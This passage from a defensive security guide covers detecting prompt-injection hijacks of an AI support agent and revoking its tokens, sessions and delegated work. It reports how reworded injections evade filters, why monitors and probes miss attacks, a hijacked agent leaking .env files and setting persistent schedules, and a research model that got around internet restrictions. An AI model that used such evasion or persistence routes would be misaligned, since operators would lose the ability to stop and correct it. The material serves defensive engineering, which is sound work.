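Checking the recipient didn't fix this. Leong collected 129 legitimate emails that agents had sent to outside clients, suppliers and auditors. A rule against outside recipients flagged all of them, and a rule that also required an earlier retrieval flagged 58. The support agent's job is to look things up and email people outside the company, so a similar rule based on customer lookups would flag nearly all of its 2,000 daily replies. Leong has withdrawn a recommendation to use the sequence as a first filter.

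### Four kinds of detector

| Detector | What sets it off | Who can run it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Text that resembles an injection | Any operator | Misses unfamiliar forms, and can't tell whether the agent obeyed |
| Sequence monitor | A suspicious combination of actions | An operator who can join logs from several services | Normal work often looks the same |
| Decoy credential or record | Use of something that has no legitimate use | Any operator | Misses attackers who never touch the decoy |
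| Activation probe | Signs inside the model that it has read an injection | The model's provider, or an operator who hosts an open model | Needs new training or adjustment for each model |

**Input classifiers** score each piece of text before or while the agent reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 of them on the kind of text that agents receive from tools, such as database records and confirmations. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, to collect harmless outputs, then planted attacks and replayed the same calls. The τ-bench attacks fit the example well because Liu hid them in a retailer's product names, which a marketplace seller could write. A third set, BIPIA, has attacks inside emails, tables and programming answers.

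The table shows the share of attacks that five of the classifiers each caught when Liu set them to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless text. The last column shows false alarms at each classifier's default setting.

| Classifier | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | False alarms on τ-bench by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
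| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 46.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 11.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 66.9% |

A buyer who compared classifiers only on BIPIA would choose PIGuard, but its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. In the AgentDojo environment, PIGuard gave the harmless message "Password updated" an injection score of 1.00. On τ-bench, it was no better at catching attacks whose text was in its training data, detecting 52.1% of those and 55.8% of the others. Liu concludes that a classifier works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs, and advises operators to test it on their own agent's tool outputs.

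The retailer would probably get worse results than these, because Liu used fixed attacks and a real attacker can rewrite an email until it passes. Giovanny and colleagues found that one group of filters stopped all instructions written in the usual form. When the researchers reworded the instructions to remove the telltale markers, 47.7–49.5% got through, about as many as with no filter.

**Sequence monitors** track what the agent does over time. They can catch an attacker who splits a false claim into several harmless-looking parts, an attack that Giovanny and colleagues found evaded every check on single pieces of text. But a monitor that looks for any unusual behaviour raises many false alarms. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes one that seemed promising at first but flagged 92% of harmless cases when its developers tried more varied inputs. Comparing each response only with earlier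 responses to the same prompt reduced this to 30%. At that rate, the retailer's monitor would still wrongly flag 600 emails a day. The monitor in the paper also caught only 60% of attacks in which the model carried out an instruction without mentioning it in its output.

A monitor designed around one agent's job can be more precise. In the credentials plan, for example, the supervisor uses a sequence monitor of this kind to check whether every customer the agent looked up had written in.

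**Decoys** should cause few false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. The retailer could put a fake API key in a file that the agent never needs and ask the service that issued it to report any attempt to use it. In the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, the agent uploaded its ".env" files. A decoy key in one of those files would have raised an alarm as soon as the thief tried it. A security scanner that tests keys could also set off the alarm.

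A hijacked support agent that only misuses its normal tools would never touch that key. The retailer can also add fake customer records to its database, but these mainly help detect bulk theft. With ten fake records among 100,000, an attacker who opens 300 at random has about a 3% chance of hitting one. Exporting the whole database copies all ten, and the retailer gets an alert if it monitors exports for them or if someone later writes to one of the fake addresses.

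### What probes can and can't do

A probe is a small classifier trained to find signs of an injection in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes on six models to tell documents containing memory-poisoning text from clean ones. The best single-layer probe for each model scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless case (guessing scores 0.5).

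The probes did less well when the researchers moved them from one model to another. With a simple method of matching the two models' activations, transferred probes scored 0.48–0.54, about the same as guessing. Rotating one model's activations to line up with the other's raised this to 0.74–0.85, compared with 0.77–0.88 for probes trained directly on the target model. An operator who switches models therefore has to retrain or realign the probe and test it again.

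A classifier can also reach a high AUROC by using clues other than the injection itself. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that a classifier using only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts scored 0.91–0.98 in the usual test. They then tried standard probes on harmless cases that matched the attacks more closely. At the default setting, the probes flagged a median of 80% of injection-free cases from the same point in the same task, and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack.

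Adding similar harmless cases to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11% in applications the probe had trained on. With a stricter threshold, the improved probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probe. In new applications, the improved probe caught 82% and the standard probe 80%. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who write text specifically to evade the probe.

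Probes need access to the activations, so the retailer can run them only if it hosts an open model. If it rents a model through an API, only the provider can run them, and the retailer depends on the provider to pass on alerts. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic uses such probes on tool outputs in many of its products. They also trained an ordinary text filter on their improved data, which any operator could do. In new applications, it caught 87% of successful attacks when they set its threshold on that application's own traffic, but only 38% when they kept the threshold from the training applications.

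A probe detects that the model has read an injection, but not whether the model obeyed it. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B attended to the injected text, but none of the attacks on it succeeded.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose one in 10,000 of the retailer's emails is malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Liu's results suggest that this accuracy is optimistic.

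- The mailbox gets 2,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.2 malicious emails a day.
- The classifier catches 0.2 × 95% = 0.19 of them a day, or one about every five days.
- It also flags 1% of the other emails, which is about 20 a day.

Only 0.19 of about 20.19 daily alerts, or 0.94%, are real, so staff would go through about 106 alerts for each real one. Leong calculated almost the same figure, 0.97%, for a detector that catches 98% of attacks, assuming the same false alarm and attack rates.

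Even catching every malicious email would raise the share of true alerts only to 0.99%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%. This is why *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) recommends judging detectors at low false-alarm rates instead of by overall accuracy. Screening more items also produces more false alerts. If the retailer ran the classifier on all 14,400 daily tool results at a 1% false-alarm rate, it would get 144 false alerts a day.

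The share of alerts that are true also depends heavily on how common attacks are. Kale and Vishwanath assume that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack, which they say is close to an estimate for résumés and higher than estimates for web pages. If 1% of the retailer's emails were malicious, about 49% of alerts would be true. A sudden rise in alerts is itself a useful warning. If an attacker sends 100 variations of an email in one day, the classifier raises about 115 alerts instead of the usual 20, and more than 80% of them are true.

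### When to cut access

If the classifier scores an email before the agent reads it, the easiest response is to set that email aside for staff. At three minutes each, 20 false alerts a day take an hour. The decision is harder when the agent has already read the email, perhaps because the classifier runs alongside the agent to avoid delaying replies.

The retailer should then cut access if

probability of compromise × loss from waiting > cost of the outage

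The loss from waiting is the extra harm the agent could do before a person would otherwise have stopped it. Suppose an outage costs $500 in late replies and staff time, and every malicious email that gets through hijacks the agent. After one classifier alert, the probability of compromise is 0.94%, so cutting access is worthwhile only if the loss from waiting exceeds $500 ÷ 0.0094, or about $53,000. At that probability, an operator would shut the mailbox about 106 times, on average, to stop one real attack.

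A hijacked agent that leaks 300 records an hour can leak 50 in the ten minutes staff need to decide whether to cut its access. To justify cutting access after a single alert, the retailer would have to value each record at more than $1,000. If the agent followed the instructions in only one malicious email in ten, the total loss would have to exceed about $530,000 to justify the same response. How often an agent follows malicious instructions depends on the task. In one of Leong's tests, poisoned records redirected the agent's email in all 60 meeting follow-ups but in none of 60 compliance reports.

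Adding a second signal changes the estimated probability of compromise more than improving the classifier would. Suppose the check for unrelated customer lookups flags 90% of real hijacks and 1% of harmless cases, and its errors are independent of the classifier's. When both flag the same case, the probability of compromise is 46%.

| Evidence | Response | Cost of the response | Loss from waiting must exceed |
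|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alert | Cut all access | $500 | $53,000 |
| Classifier alert | Block outgoing messages | $20 | $2,100 |
| Both signals | Cut all access | $500 | $1,100 |
| Both signals | Block outgoing messages | $20 | $43 |

But detectors often make the same mistakes. A customer who forwards a long thread about a relative's order might trigger both checks. If the second check flagged 20% of the classifier's false alerts instead of 1%, the probability would be only 4%, and the loss would have to exceed about $12,200 to justify a full cut. The retailer can measure this overlap by running both checks on a few weeks of old email.

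Blocking outgoing messages causes little disruption because the agent can keep reading email and drafting replies, which the mail server can hold and send later. The block doesn't stop the agent from requesting refunds or changing records, so the retailer should count only the loss it prevents. If it prevents 80% of the loss, the threshold after one classifier alert rises from $2,100 to about $2,700.

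The rule slightly overstates the cost of acting early, since a real compromise will eventually lead to an outage anyway. Correcting for this changes little after one weak alert, but with both signals it lowers the threshold for a full cut from about $1,100 to $585.

### Automatic and human decisions

Whether a person or a program should cut the agent's access depends on how long the person would take to respond. Suppose each leaked record costs the retailer $20. During the day, waiting ten minutes for staff puts 50 records at risk, a loss of $1,000, which is above the $585 threshold for a full cut after two signals. But if the program immediately blocks outgoing messages and this prevents 80% of the loss, only $200 remains at risk, so a person can decide whether to cut the rest of the agent's access. At night, staff may not respond for eight hours, and the agent could leak 2,400 records,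 a loss of $48,000. Even with the same block, $9,600 would remain at risk. If the outage still costs $500 because few customers expect a reply before morning, the program should cut all access without waiting for staff.

Automatic cuts also let attackers cause an outage. If one alarming email is enough to shut down the mailbox, anyone who knows the address can shut it down repeatedly. The retailer can avoid this by letting suspicious text trigger only the less disruptive responses and reserving the automatic full cut for evidence from the agent's actions, such as an unrelated lookup or the use of a decoy key. For other cases, it can set the program to cut access if nobody answers the alert within ten minutes.

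Few companies automatically block actions outside an agent's scope. In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) asked 418 IT and security professionals what happens when an agent exceeds its scope. Human approval was the most common answer, at 38%, while 24% said their organisation requires the action to be logged and 11% said it blocks the action automatically. These answers concern single actions, so they don't show how many companies automatically revoke an agent's access.

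When fewer than 1% of alerts are true, it makes sense to be cautious about automatically cutting all of an agent's access. There is less reason for caution when an agent tries to do something its written permissions exclude, because it has broken a definite rule and blocking that one action disrupts little.

The survey's figures are rough. Token Security, which sells identity controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and respondents described their own organisations' practices. Respondents may also be overconfident, since 68% said they had good visibility of their agents, but 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year. Results also vary between surveys, with 65% of respondents in this one reporting an agent-related incident in the past year, compared with 47% in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI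 Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which another security vendor, Zenity, commissioned.

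## Revoking tokens and sessions across services

No single command ends an agent's access, because each service checks credentials itself, and some of those checks don't involve the issuer. In the example timeline, the retailer decides to cut off the support agent at 16:50 on Wednesday. Staff cancel the refresh token immediately, but the customer-records service keeps responding to the agent's requests for another hour.

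### What revocation does to each credential

Access tokens come in two common forms. An opaque token is a random string that the service sends to the issuer to find out who it belongs to and what it permits. Once the issuer cancels the token, the next lookup fails. A self-contained token carries this information and the issuer's digital signature. The service checks the signature and expiry time locally, so it accepts a cancelled token until the token expires. The retailer's customer-records service uses self-contained tokens.

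*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way to cancel a token. The client sends the token to a dedicated address at the authorization server. The standard requires servers to be able to cancel refresh tokens, but only recommends that they also be able to cancel access tokens. If a server can do both, cancelling a refresh token should also cancel every access token from the same grant. Cancelling an access token may leave the refresh token working.

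Revoking one token cuts off more access on some servers than on others. The server described in Connect2id's *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint* revokes all of a client's tokens for a user when the client revokes one of them. Curity warns that a client with a live refresh token can still get new access tokens after the old one is gone. Operators should find out in advance how their own token issuer behaves.

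Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the revocation procedure for routine events, such as a user logging out or uninstalling an application, not as a defence against token theft. The server returns the same success code whether it has cancelled a token or received an invalid one, so someone using the procedure in an emergency could easily misread the result. If they paste in a token with the last character missing, the server reports success but the real token still works. The issuer's servers may also take a while to share a revocation with one another.

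Only the client that received a token can cancel it this way, and its request must include the token. The retailer's logs contain only a fingerprint of each token, so staff can't cancel one from the log. They have to send the request through the credential broker, which holds the tokens, or cancel the grant on the issuer's administration page. If an attacker may control the broker, staff should use the administration page.

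Refresh tokens are usually the quickest to revoke because the client can use them only at the issuer. Agents often need them because a long task can outlast its first access token, as South notes.

A static API key usually works until someone deletes it at the service that issued it. Deleting it cuts off every legitimate program that uses it. Dodds (2026) observes in *How to revoke AI agent access in one place* that this makes people hesitate to revoke shared keys during an incident. To avoid an outage, operators can create a new key, move the legitimate programs to it and then delete the old one. But the old key works throughout the changeover, so if an attacker may have a copy, it is safer to delete it first and accept the outage.

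Browser sessions depend on a cookie, a small piece of data that a website gives the browser after login. Anyone who copies the cookie may be able to use the account without the password. If the website keeps a list of open sessions, staff can end the session by deleting its entry. If the cookie contains signed login data instead, the site may accept it until it expires. Many companies have an identity provider, a system where staff sign in once to use many applications. Signing an account out of the identity provider or changing its password doesn't necessarily end sessions already open in those applications.

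### Denying AWS credentials by their issue time

The credentials plan gives the support agent no cloud role. Suppose the retailer had attached an AWS role, and an attacker copied its temporary credentials at 15:10, just after AWS issued them. Role credentials can last up to 12 hours, so the attacker could use them until 03:10 the next morning.

AWS has no command for cancelling one set of temporary credentials. Each set does record when AWS issued it, however, and the operator can attach a policy to the role that rejects credentials issued before a chosen time:

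- Effect: deny
- Actions: all
- Resources: all
- Condition: `aws:TokenIssueTime` is earlier than 16:51 on Wednesday

AWS evaluates this policy on every request, and a deny overrides any permission the role has, so the attacker's copy from 15:10 stops working once the policy has spread through AWS's systems. The "Revoke active sessions" button in the AWS console adds the policy with the current time filled in.

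An operator who writes the policy by hand has to give the time in UTC. If someone in New York enters 16:51 local time as if it were UTC, the cutoff is set to 11:51 local time, and credentials issued at 15:10 keep working.

The policy also rejects the older credentials of every other program that uses the role, so those programs have to get new ones. A hijacked program that is still running at 16:52 with the role attached can also get new credentials, which the policy will allow. The operator should therefore stop the program first, or set the cutoff several hours ahead and keep the role unusable until then.

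### Asking the issuer or checking locally

A service can check whether a token is still valid by sending it to the issuer, a method that RFC 7662 defines as introspection. The issuer returns a short record whose "active" field is true or false. If the token is active, the record can also include its scopes and expiry time. An issuer can support introspection for self-contained tokens too, so the retailer could speed up revocation without changing its token type.

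Introspection adds a network trip to each call. If that trip takes 20 milliseconds, it adds about five minutes a day across the support agent's 14,400 calls, which nobody would notice in an agent that makes one call every six seconds. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* also describes the extra delay as acceptable in most cases. Introspection is harder to accept for a service that handles 10,000 requests a second, because the issuer would have to answer a lookup for each one.

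Services often reduce the load by caching the issuer's answer and reusing it for a while. The table covers the case where one service receives all of the support agent's calls.

| How the service checks the token | Lookups a day | Most calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the issuer on every call | 14,400 | 0 |
| Keeps each answer for 1 minute | About 1,440 | 10 |
| Keeps each answer for 5 minutes | About 288 | 50 |
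| Checks locally until a 60-minute token expires | 0 | 600 |

OpenAI's *Control Room*, a system for stopping jobs on the company's research infrastructure, halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The 35 seconds does not include the time needed to detect the problem.

A service that depends on the issuer needs a rule for when it can't reach the issuer. If it fails open, it accepts tokens it can't check. During a two-hour outage, an agent whose token the retailer had already revoked could make 1,200 more calls. An attacker able to overload the issuer could cause the outage deliberately. If the service fails closed, it refuses every request it can't check. About 167 customer emails would then wait for an answer, and everyone else who relies on the same issuer would lose access.

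*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that Control Room fails closed. That makes sense for research jobs, which can usually wait. The retailer could instead let its services rely on the issuer's last answer for up to five minutes and refuse requests after that. A brief fault would then have little effect on customers, and a revoked agent could make at most 50 calls.

Services can also download a list of revoked tokens and check it locally. A revocation takes effect at each service when that service next downloads the list. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) mentions a draft standard for compressed lists of this kind.

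### Telling services that access has ended

Parecki's proposal covers cases where a security team knows which account an attacker is using but doesn't have any of its tokens. A security tool or identity provider sends the authorization server the name of the account, and the server must cancel all of that account's refresh tokens. It should also cancel the access tokens if it can, and it must make the user sign in again before it issues new tokens.

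This works best if the agent has its own account. If it uses the customer-service manager's account, the manager also has to sign in again everywhere. Parecki warns that an attacker who controlled the revocation tool could log out many users at once, so the tool's own credential should permit only revocation. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, not a finished standard, and the February 2026 version was due to expire on 29 August.

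The server replies with a code meaning that revocation has begun. Revocation may finish later, and some access tokens may keep working until they expire. The proposal allows the server to send a second message through the Shared Signals Framework when it has finished, but doesn't require it.

The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for companies to notify one another about security events. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines events that affect access, such as the end of a session or a change to a credential. If the retailer's identity provider and mail service both supported it, revocation would work as follows:

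1. The mail service arranges in advance to receive events from the identity provider. They agree on which accounts and events to include, and on whether the identity provider sends each event immediately or the mail service collects them at intervals.
2. Staff disable the support agent's account at the identity provider.
3. The identity provider writes a signed message that names the account and reports that its session has ended. The standard calls this a security event token, although nobody can use it to gain access.
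4. The mail service receives the message, checks the signature and the intended recipient, and acknowledges it.
5. The mail service finds the matching account, ends its sessions and marks its existing tokens as invalid.
6. The agent sends its next request, and the mail service refuses it. The client then asks the identity provider for a new token, but the identity provider refuses because staff have disabled the account.

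The acknowledgement in step 4 confirms only that the message arrived. The framework doesn't force the mail service to end the session, and a service that doesn't support the framework never receives the message. The retailer would have to add support to its own customer-records server.

Microsoft uses continuous access evaluation between Entra ID, its identity provider, and some of its own services. In 2025, its documentation listed Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams, and said most events could take up to 15 minutes to have an effect. At the support agent's pace of 10 calls a minute, that allows up to 150 calls, compared with up to 600 for a self-contained token that lasts an hour.

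Because these services can learn of a revocation early, Microsoft lets the tokens last up to 28 hours. If a notice failed to arrive, an agent with a new token could make up to 16,800 calls before it expired. Coverage was also narrower for identities that belong to software, for which the documentation listed only Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft's services. An operator therefore has to check that the protection covers both the service and its agent's type of account.

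### An inventory of what to revoke

Staff can revoke only the credentials they know about. Dodds describes a team whose agents have a GitHub token in one configuration file, a payment key in an ".env" file, another token in a second agent's configuration, and a Slack token in an old chat transcript. Each provider has its own page for cancelling credentials, and nobody has the full list. Dodds has a commercial interest in the problem because he sells a broker that puts access behind one connection, but the Salesloft case shows the same difficulty. Google revoked Drift's email tokens about eight days after the Salesforce tokens stopped working.

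In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises operators to list all their agents and divide them into small groups. They can then give each agent its own identity and use their cloud platform's existing controls to revoke it.

For each credential, the retailer should record how to cancel it, who may cancel it, which other programs use it and how long it can keep working after cancellation. The table lists these details for the credentials plan, with invented times. It also includes a credential the plan missed, which the order-lookup server uses to sign in to a courier's website and fetch delivery updates.

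| Credential | How to cancel it | Who can do it | Longest use after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity key | Disable the agent's account | Engineer on call | 1 minute |
| Refresh token | Cancel the grant on the mail provider's administration page | Engineer on call | 2 minutes |
| Mailbox token | Wait for it to expire | No one needs to act | 4 minutes |
| Search, order, reply and refund tokens | Cancel them at the retailer's own issuer, which the services ask on every call | Engineer on call | 4 minutes |
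| Database key | Delete it and install a new one on the customer-records server | Database administrator | 30 minutes |
| Session on the courier's website | Change the password, then sign out every device | Logistics manager | 40 minutes |

The retailer's revocation lag is 40 minutes, but the agent's own tokens stop working within four, so faster token checks would not shorten the lag. Letting the on-call engineer replace the database key and sign in to the courier account would shorten it, because most of the delay in both steps comes from finding the right person.

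### The order of revocation for the support agent

The order matters because an attacker can use one credential, such as a refresh token, to replace another. The engineer on call should therefore work through these steps:

1. **16:50: Block outgoing tools at the gateway.** The engineer blocks replies and refund requests, then customer search. The retailer controls the gateway, so it doesn't have to wait for another company, and a hijacked agent can't leak more records through these tools once the block takes effect. The block doesn't stop a thief who has a token and calls a service directly.
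2. **16:51: Disable the agent's identity.** Otherwise the agent, or anyone with its identity key, could sign in again and get new tokens. The engineer disables the account without deleting it, so that investigators can still see what access it had.
3. **16:52: Revoke the grants and refresh tokens.** The mail provider may not know that the retailer has disabled the agent's identity, and it would go on renewing the mailbox token.
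4. **16:54: Deny the remaining access tokens.** The engineer cancels the tokens that services look up at the retailer's issuer. The last mailbox token expires at about the same time. If a service accepted long-lived tokens without asking the issuer, the engineer would have to add them to a list of refused tokens at that service. An AWS role would need the policy based on issue time here.
5. **17:20: Replace static keys.** The database administrator replaces the database key and any other key the agent could have read. If staff did this while the agent was still working, the agent might read the new keys too.
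6. **17:30: End downstream sessions.** The logistics manager changes the courier password and signs out every device. Anyone who still had a working password could open a new session as soon as staff ended the old one.

The times show when each step takes effect. The engineer should call the database administrator and the logistics manager at 16:50, so they can prepare during the earlier steps. The first four steps are simple enough to script, and a script also prevents someone under pressure from doing them in the wrong order.

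If a credential has been stolen, the gateway block may achieve nothing, so the engineer should move on to the next step without waiting to see whether the suspicious activity stops. Jobs the agent has already queued and tokens it has passed to other agents need to be handled separately.

### What a kill switch cuts

Vendors use the term "kill switch" for products that stop an agent in quite different ways.

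| What the switch cuts | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | The agent gets no new output, so it can't choose another call | Calls already under way; a thief with a stolen credential |
| Process | The running agent | A copy on another machine; a thief with a stolen credential |
| Network | Traffic from the agent through that network | An agent hosted in a provider's cloud; a thief with a stolen credential |
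| Credentials | New requests from both the agent and a thief | Self-contained tokens until they expire; jobs that services have already accepted |

In November 2026, CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch, which lets an administrator stop an agent, keep it from restarting on chosen machines and cut off its access to the company's network. At launch, the product could stop agents only "at the Gateway", but the ability to stop them on the computer where they run was due "soon". CrowdStrike (2026) describes the product as quick control over access to AI models, which suggests that its gateway sits between the agent and its model, unlike the retailer's, which sits between the agent and its tools.

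The announcement doesn't mention revoking credentials, which CrowdStrike offers in a separate product, Continuous Identity. If a customer used only the kill switch after a token theft, the agent would stop but the thief could still have access to the agent's accounts.

TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists several competitors to CrowdStrike's product. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, had claimed that companies building agents "never had the off button", according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. Straiker's product can revoke an agent's access to tools, APIs and data, which is closer to what the retailer needs. Trust3 AI's product can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold, so its usefulness depends on how often that score is wrong.

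In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, objects that a kill switch is a brake, and "a brake doesn’t tell you when to press it". He says the hard part is identifying the right agent in time and proving afterwards what it did. The retailer's original timeline supports him, because the hijacked agent could make 2,300 harmful calls, and even a perfect switch pressed at 16:50 would prevent only the last 600, after 1,700 had already happened.

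IT Brew discusses who may shut down an agent. A shutdown can interrupt an important service, and if the agent is part of a vendor's software, the vendor and the customer may each expect the other to decide.

A similar uncertainty delayed OpenAI in September 2026. Its monitoring system noticed that a research model had got around internet restrictions, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. In that time, the support agent could make 1,500 calls. The retailer's written procedure should therefore name the people who may start it without asking anyone else.

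## Stopping delegated and queued work

With the revocation steps above, every service rejects the support agent's requests by 17:30 on Wednesday. But at 18:00 the retailer's payment system still pays a $240 refund that the hijacked agent requested at 16:45, because the refund agent uses its own credential, which nobody had a reason to cancel.

Revoking a credential prevents new requests, but it doesn't stop work the agent has already delegated or queued. The retailer has to find that work and stop it wherever it is now.

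### What outlives a token

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* uses "carrier" for anything that can preserve, pass on or exercise authority, not only tokens.

| Carrier | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged token | The customer-records server trades the agent's token for one that opens another database | Cancelling the new token, or waiting for it to expire |
| Child token | The agent gives a translation agent a token for reading one email | Revoking the child as well as the parent |
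| Another agent's task | The refund agent is processing a refund | A refusal by the payment system |
| Queue entry | Replies are waiting on the mail server | A second check before the server sends them |
| Timer | AgentForger set up twelve hourly schedules | Deleting the schedules |
| Webhook, an address that a service contacts when something happens | The courier's system starts the agent whenever a parcel is late | Removing the address from the courier's settings |
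| Reservation | A payment provider has set aside $240 for a refund | Releasing the money, or refusing the final payment |
| Accepted operation | The bank has accepted a refund that will arrive in three days | Nothing on the retailer's side; staff have to ask the bank |

Exchanged tokens are easy to miss because the agent never holds them. A service often has to call a second service to answer a request, and *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a standard way to get a token for that call. The first service sends the token it received to the authorization server and gets back a new one that works at the second service.

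A token exchange happens once and creates no "tight linkage" between the old token and the new one. Under the standard, each implementation may decide whether revoking the old token also cancels the new one. Suppose the customer-records server exchanges the agent's token at 16:49 for one that lasts 60 minutes. If staff revoke the agent's grant at 16:52, the new token may keep working until 17:49.

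The issuer can also supply a refresh token with the new token, for clients that need access after the original credential stops working. This suits a job such as an overnight report, but it could keep access open indefinitely after a compromise. A short-lived token is much safer, such as the one-minute token in the standard's example.

Token exchange can record the original chain of authority, because Jones and colleagues define a field that can list it. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, goes too far in objecting that token exchange leaves no such record. However, the issuer may leave the field out, and a service can't determine from a list of names whether each party still has its authority.

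### Why cancelling a task doesn't prove that it stopped

Some tool calls take minutes or hours. *Tasks*, an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lets a server answer such a call with a task ID instead of a result. The client then checks the task's status at intervals. Tasks first appeared in MCP as an experimental feature in November 2025 and are expected to become a basic part of the standard.

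A client cancels a task by sending its ID in a cancellation request. The server has to acknowledge the request, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The status can remain "working" after the acknowledgement and later change to "completed". The client may also delete its own record of the task as soon as it sends the request, which could leave staff without the ID they need to check on the task. A task's time limit can't be relied on to stop the work either, because the server may only delete its record of the task when the limit passes.

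The retailer can keep its own list of tasks at the gateway, because every status check and cancellation sent over a web connection includes the task ID in a header. Staff can then keep checking each task's status after they cancel it. They should arrange separate access to the server for these checks, because the engineer disables the agent's identity at 16:51 and the server might not let anyone else check the agent's tasks.

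Another option is to avoid MCP tasks altogether by not declaring support for them in the client. The server must then return an ordinary result or an error instead of creating a task. It could still queue work without telling the client, though. For example, the refund tool could return "request received" as an ordinary result and do the work an hour later.

Cancellation works similarly in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. According to pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, which documents an A2A client library, the server tries to cancel a task but may fail because the task has finished or can't be cancelled. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* also describes cancellation as cooperative, and adds that a finished task keeps its final status.

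A2A also makes it harder to see what work remains. Agents work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work, a principle the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls opaque execution. If the refund agent had passed part of a job to a third agent, the support agent's operator might never learn of it from the protocol.

These rules are sensible for ordinary use, because no protocol can recall a payment the bank has already accepted. However, the acknowledgement is not evidence that the work has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* cites tests of agent frameworks in which tasks kept running after a cancellation or a timeout.

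### Revoking a whole tree of delegations

If every delegated credential has a recorded link to the one it came from, an operator can revoke a credential and everything derived from it at once. HashiCorp Vault, a widely used system for storing and issuing secrets, works this way. When a program uses its Vault token to create another, Vault records the first as the parent. Revoking the parent also revokes its children, their children, and any temporary credentials, such as database logins, that Vault issued under them.

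Some Vault tokens, called "orphans", have no parent. A program gets one when it logs in separately, and an administrator can also create one so that a long job can continue after the token that started it ends. Revoking the support agent's token wouldn't revoke orphans, so the retailer would have to list them separately. Vault also can't revoke a token from another issuer or cancel a refund in the payment system's queue.

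A second method leaves descendant tokens in place and checks their ancestors at each use. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* outlines a design in which every token names its parent, and the service follows these links back to the person who gave the first permission. If anyone along the chain has lost their authority, the service refuses the request. In the paper's example, a traveller's assistant has delegated flights and hotels to other agents. The traveller revokes the assistant's token as an emergency stop, and the airline and hotel discover this when they next check the chain.

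If each lookup takes 20 milliseconds, as assumed earlier, checking a chain of four tokens adds 80 milliseconds to every call. The paper also suggests a cryptographic accumulator, a compact published value that would let a service check that every token in the chain is still valid without following the links one by one. However, an accumulator is complicated to run. The paper doesn't test any of the options it proposes.

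*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. Its monitor sits outside the model and keeps a table of permissions. Each permission records its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the allowed operations and destinations, and how many more times the holder may delegate. A child permission can only narrow what its parent allows. Revoking a permission marks all its descendants as revoked, and the monitor also checks every ancestor before each action. This check matters when a queued worker starts after someone has cancelled its task.

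Tran-Truong and colleagues tested that situation in five office workflows, such as sorting email and summarising a contract. They cancelled the coordinating agent's task, then had its worker attempt a transmission that would have been legitimate before the cancellation. A plain list of permitted destinations let all five through because each destination was still on the list, while DelegateGuard refused them all.

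In a larger test, the monitor blocked all 45 violations and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. The researchers describe this as a check that the program follows its own rules, since each violation plainly broke one of them. In a more informative test, they added one unnecessary outside destination to the original permission. Thirty of the 45 attacks then succeeded, while the 15 that relied on revoked permissions still failed. Revoking a branch therefore worked even when the original permission was too broad.

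A decision takes one or two microseconds because the monitor checks only its own table. For the same reason, it can block only actions that pass through it. It would stop a worker that resumes and tries to send an email, but it can't recall an email that the mail server has already accepted, or control a worker that has its own network connection.

### A worker with two sources of authority

Revoking a branch is also difficult when several people or agents share a worker. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* gives the example of a remote worker that acts under two independent sources of authority, A and B. Under A, someone has put a message in the worker's queue and made a reservation with a provider. The operator tries to end A's authority by cancelling the task and revoking the token, and sees that the local process has stopped. But the worker can still pick up the message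 and turn the reservation into a payment.

If the operator shuts down the worker instead, it revokes too much, since this also stops the work that B authorised. Keeping the worker and only noting that B also uses it is no better, because A's message would then go through under B's authority.

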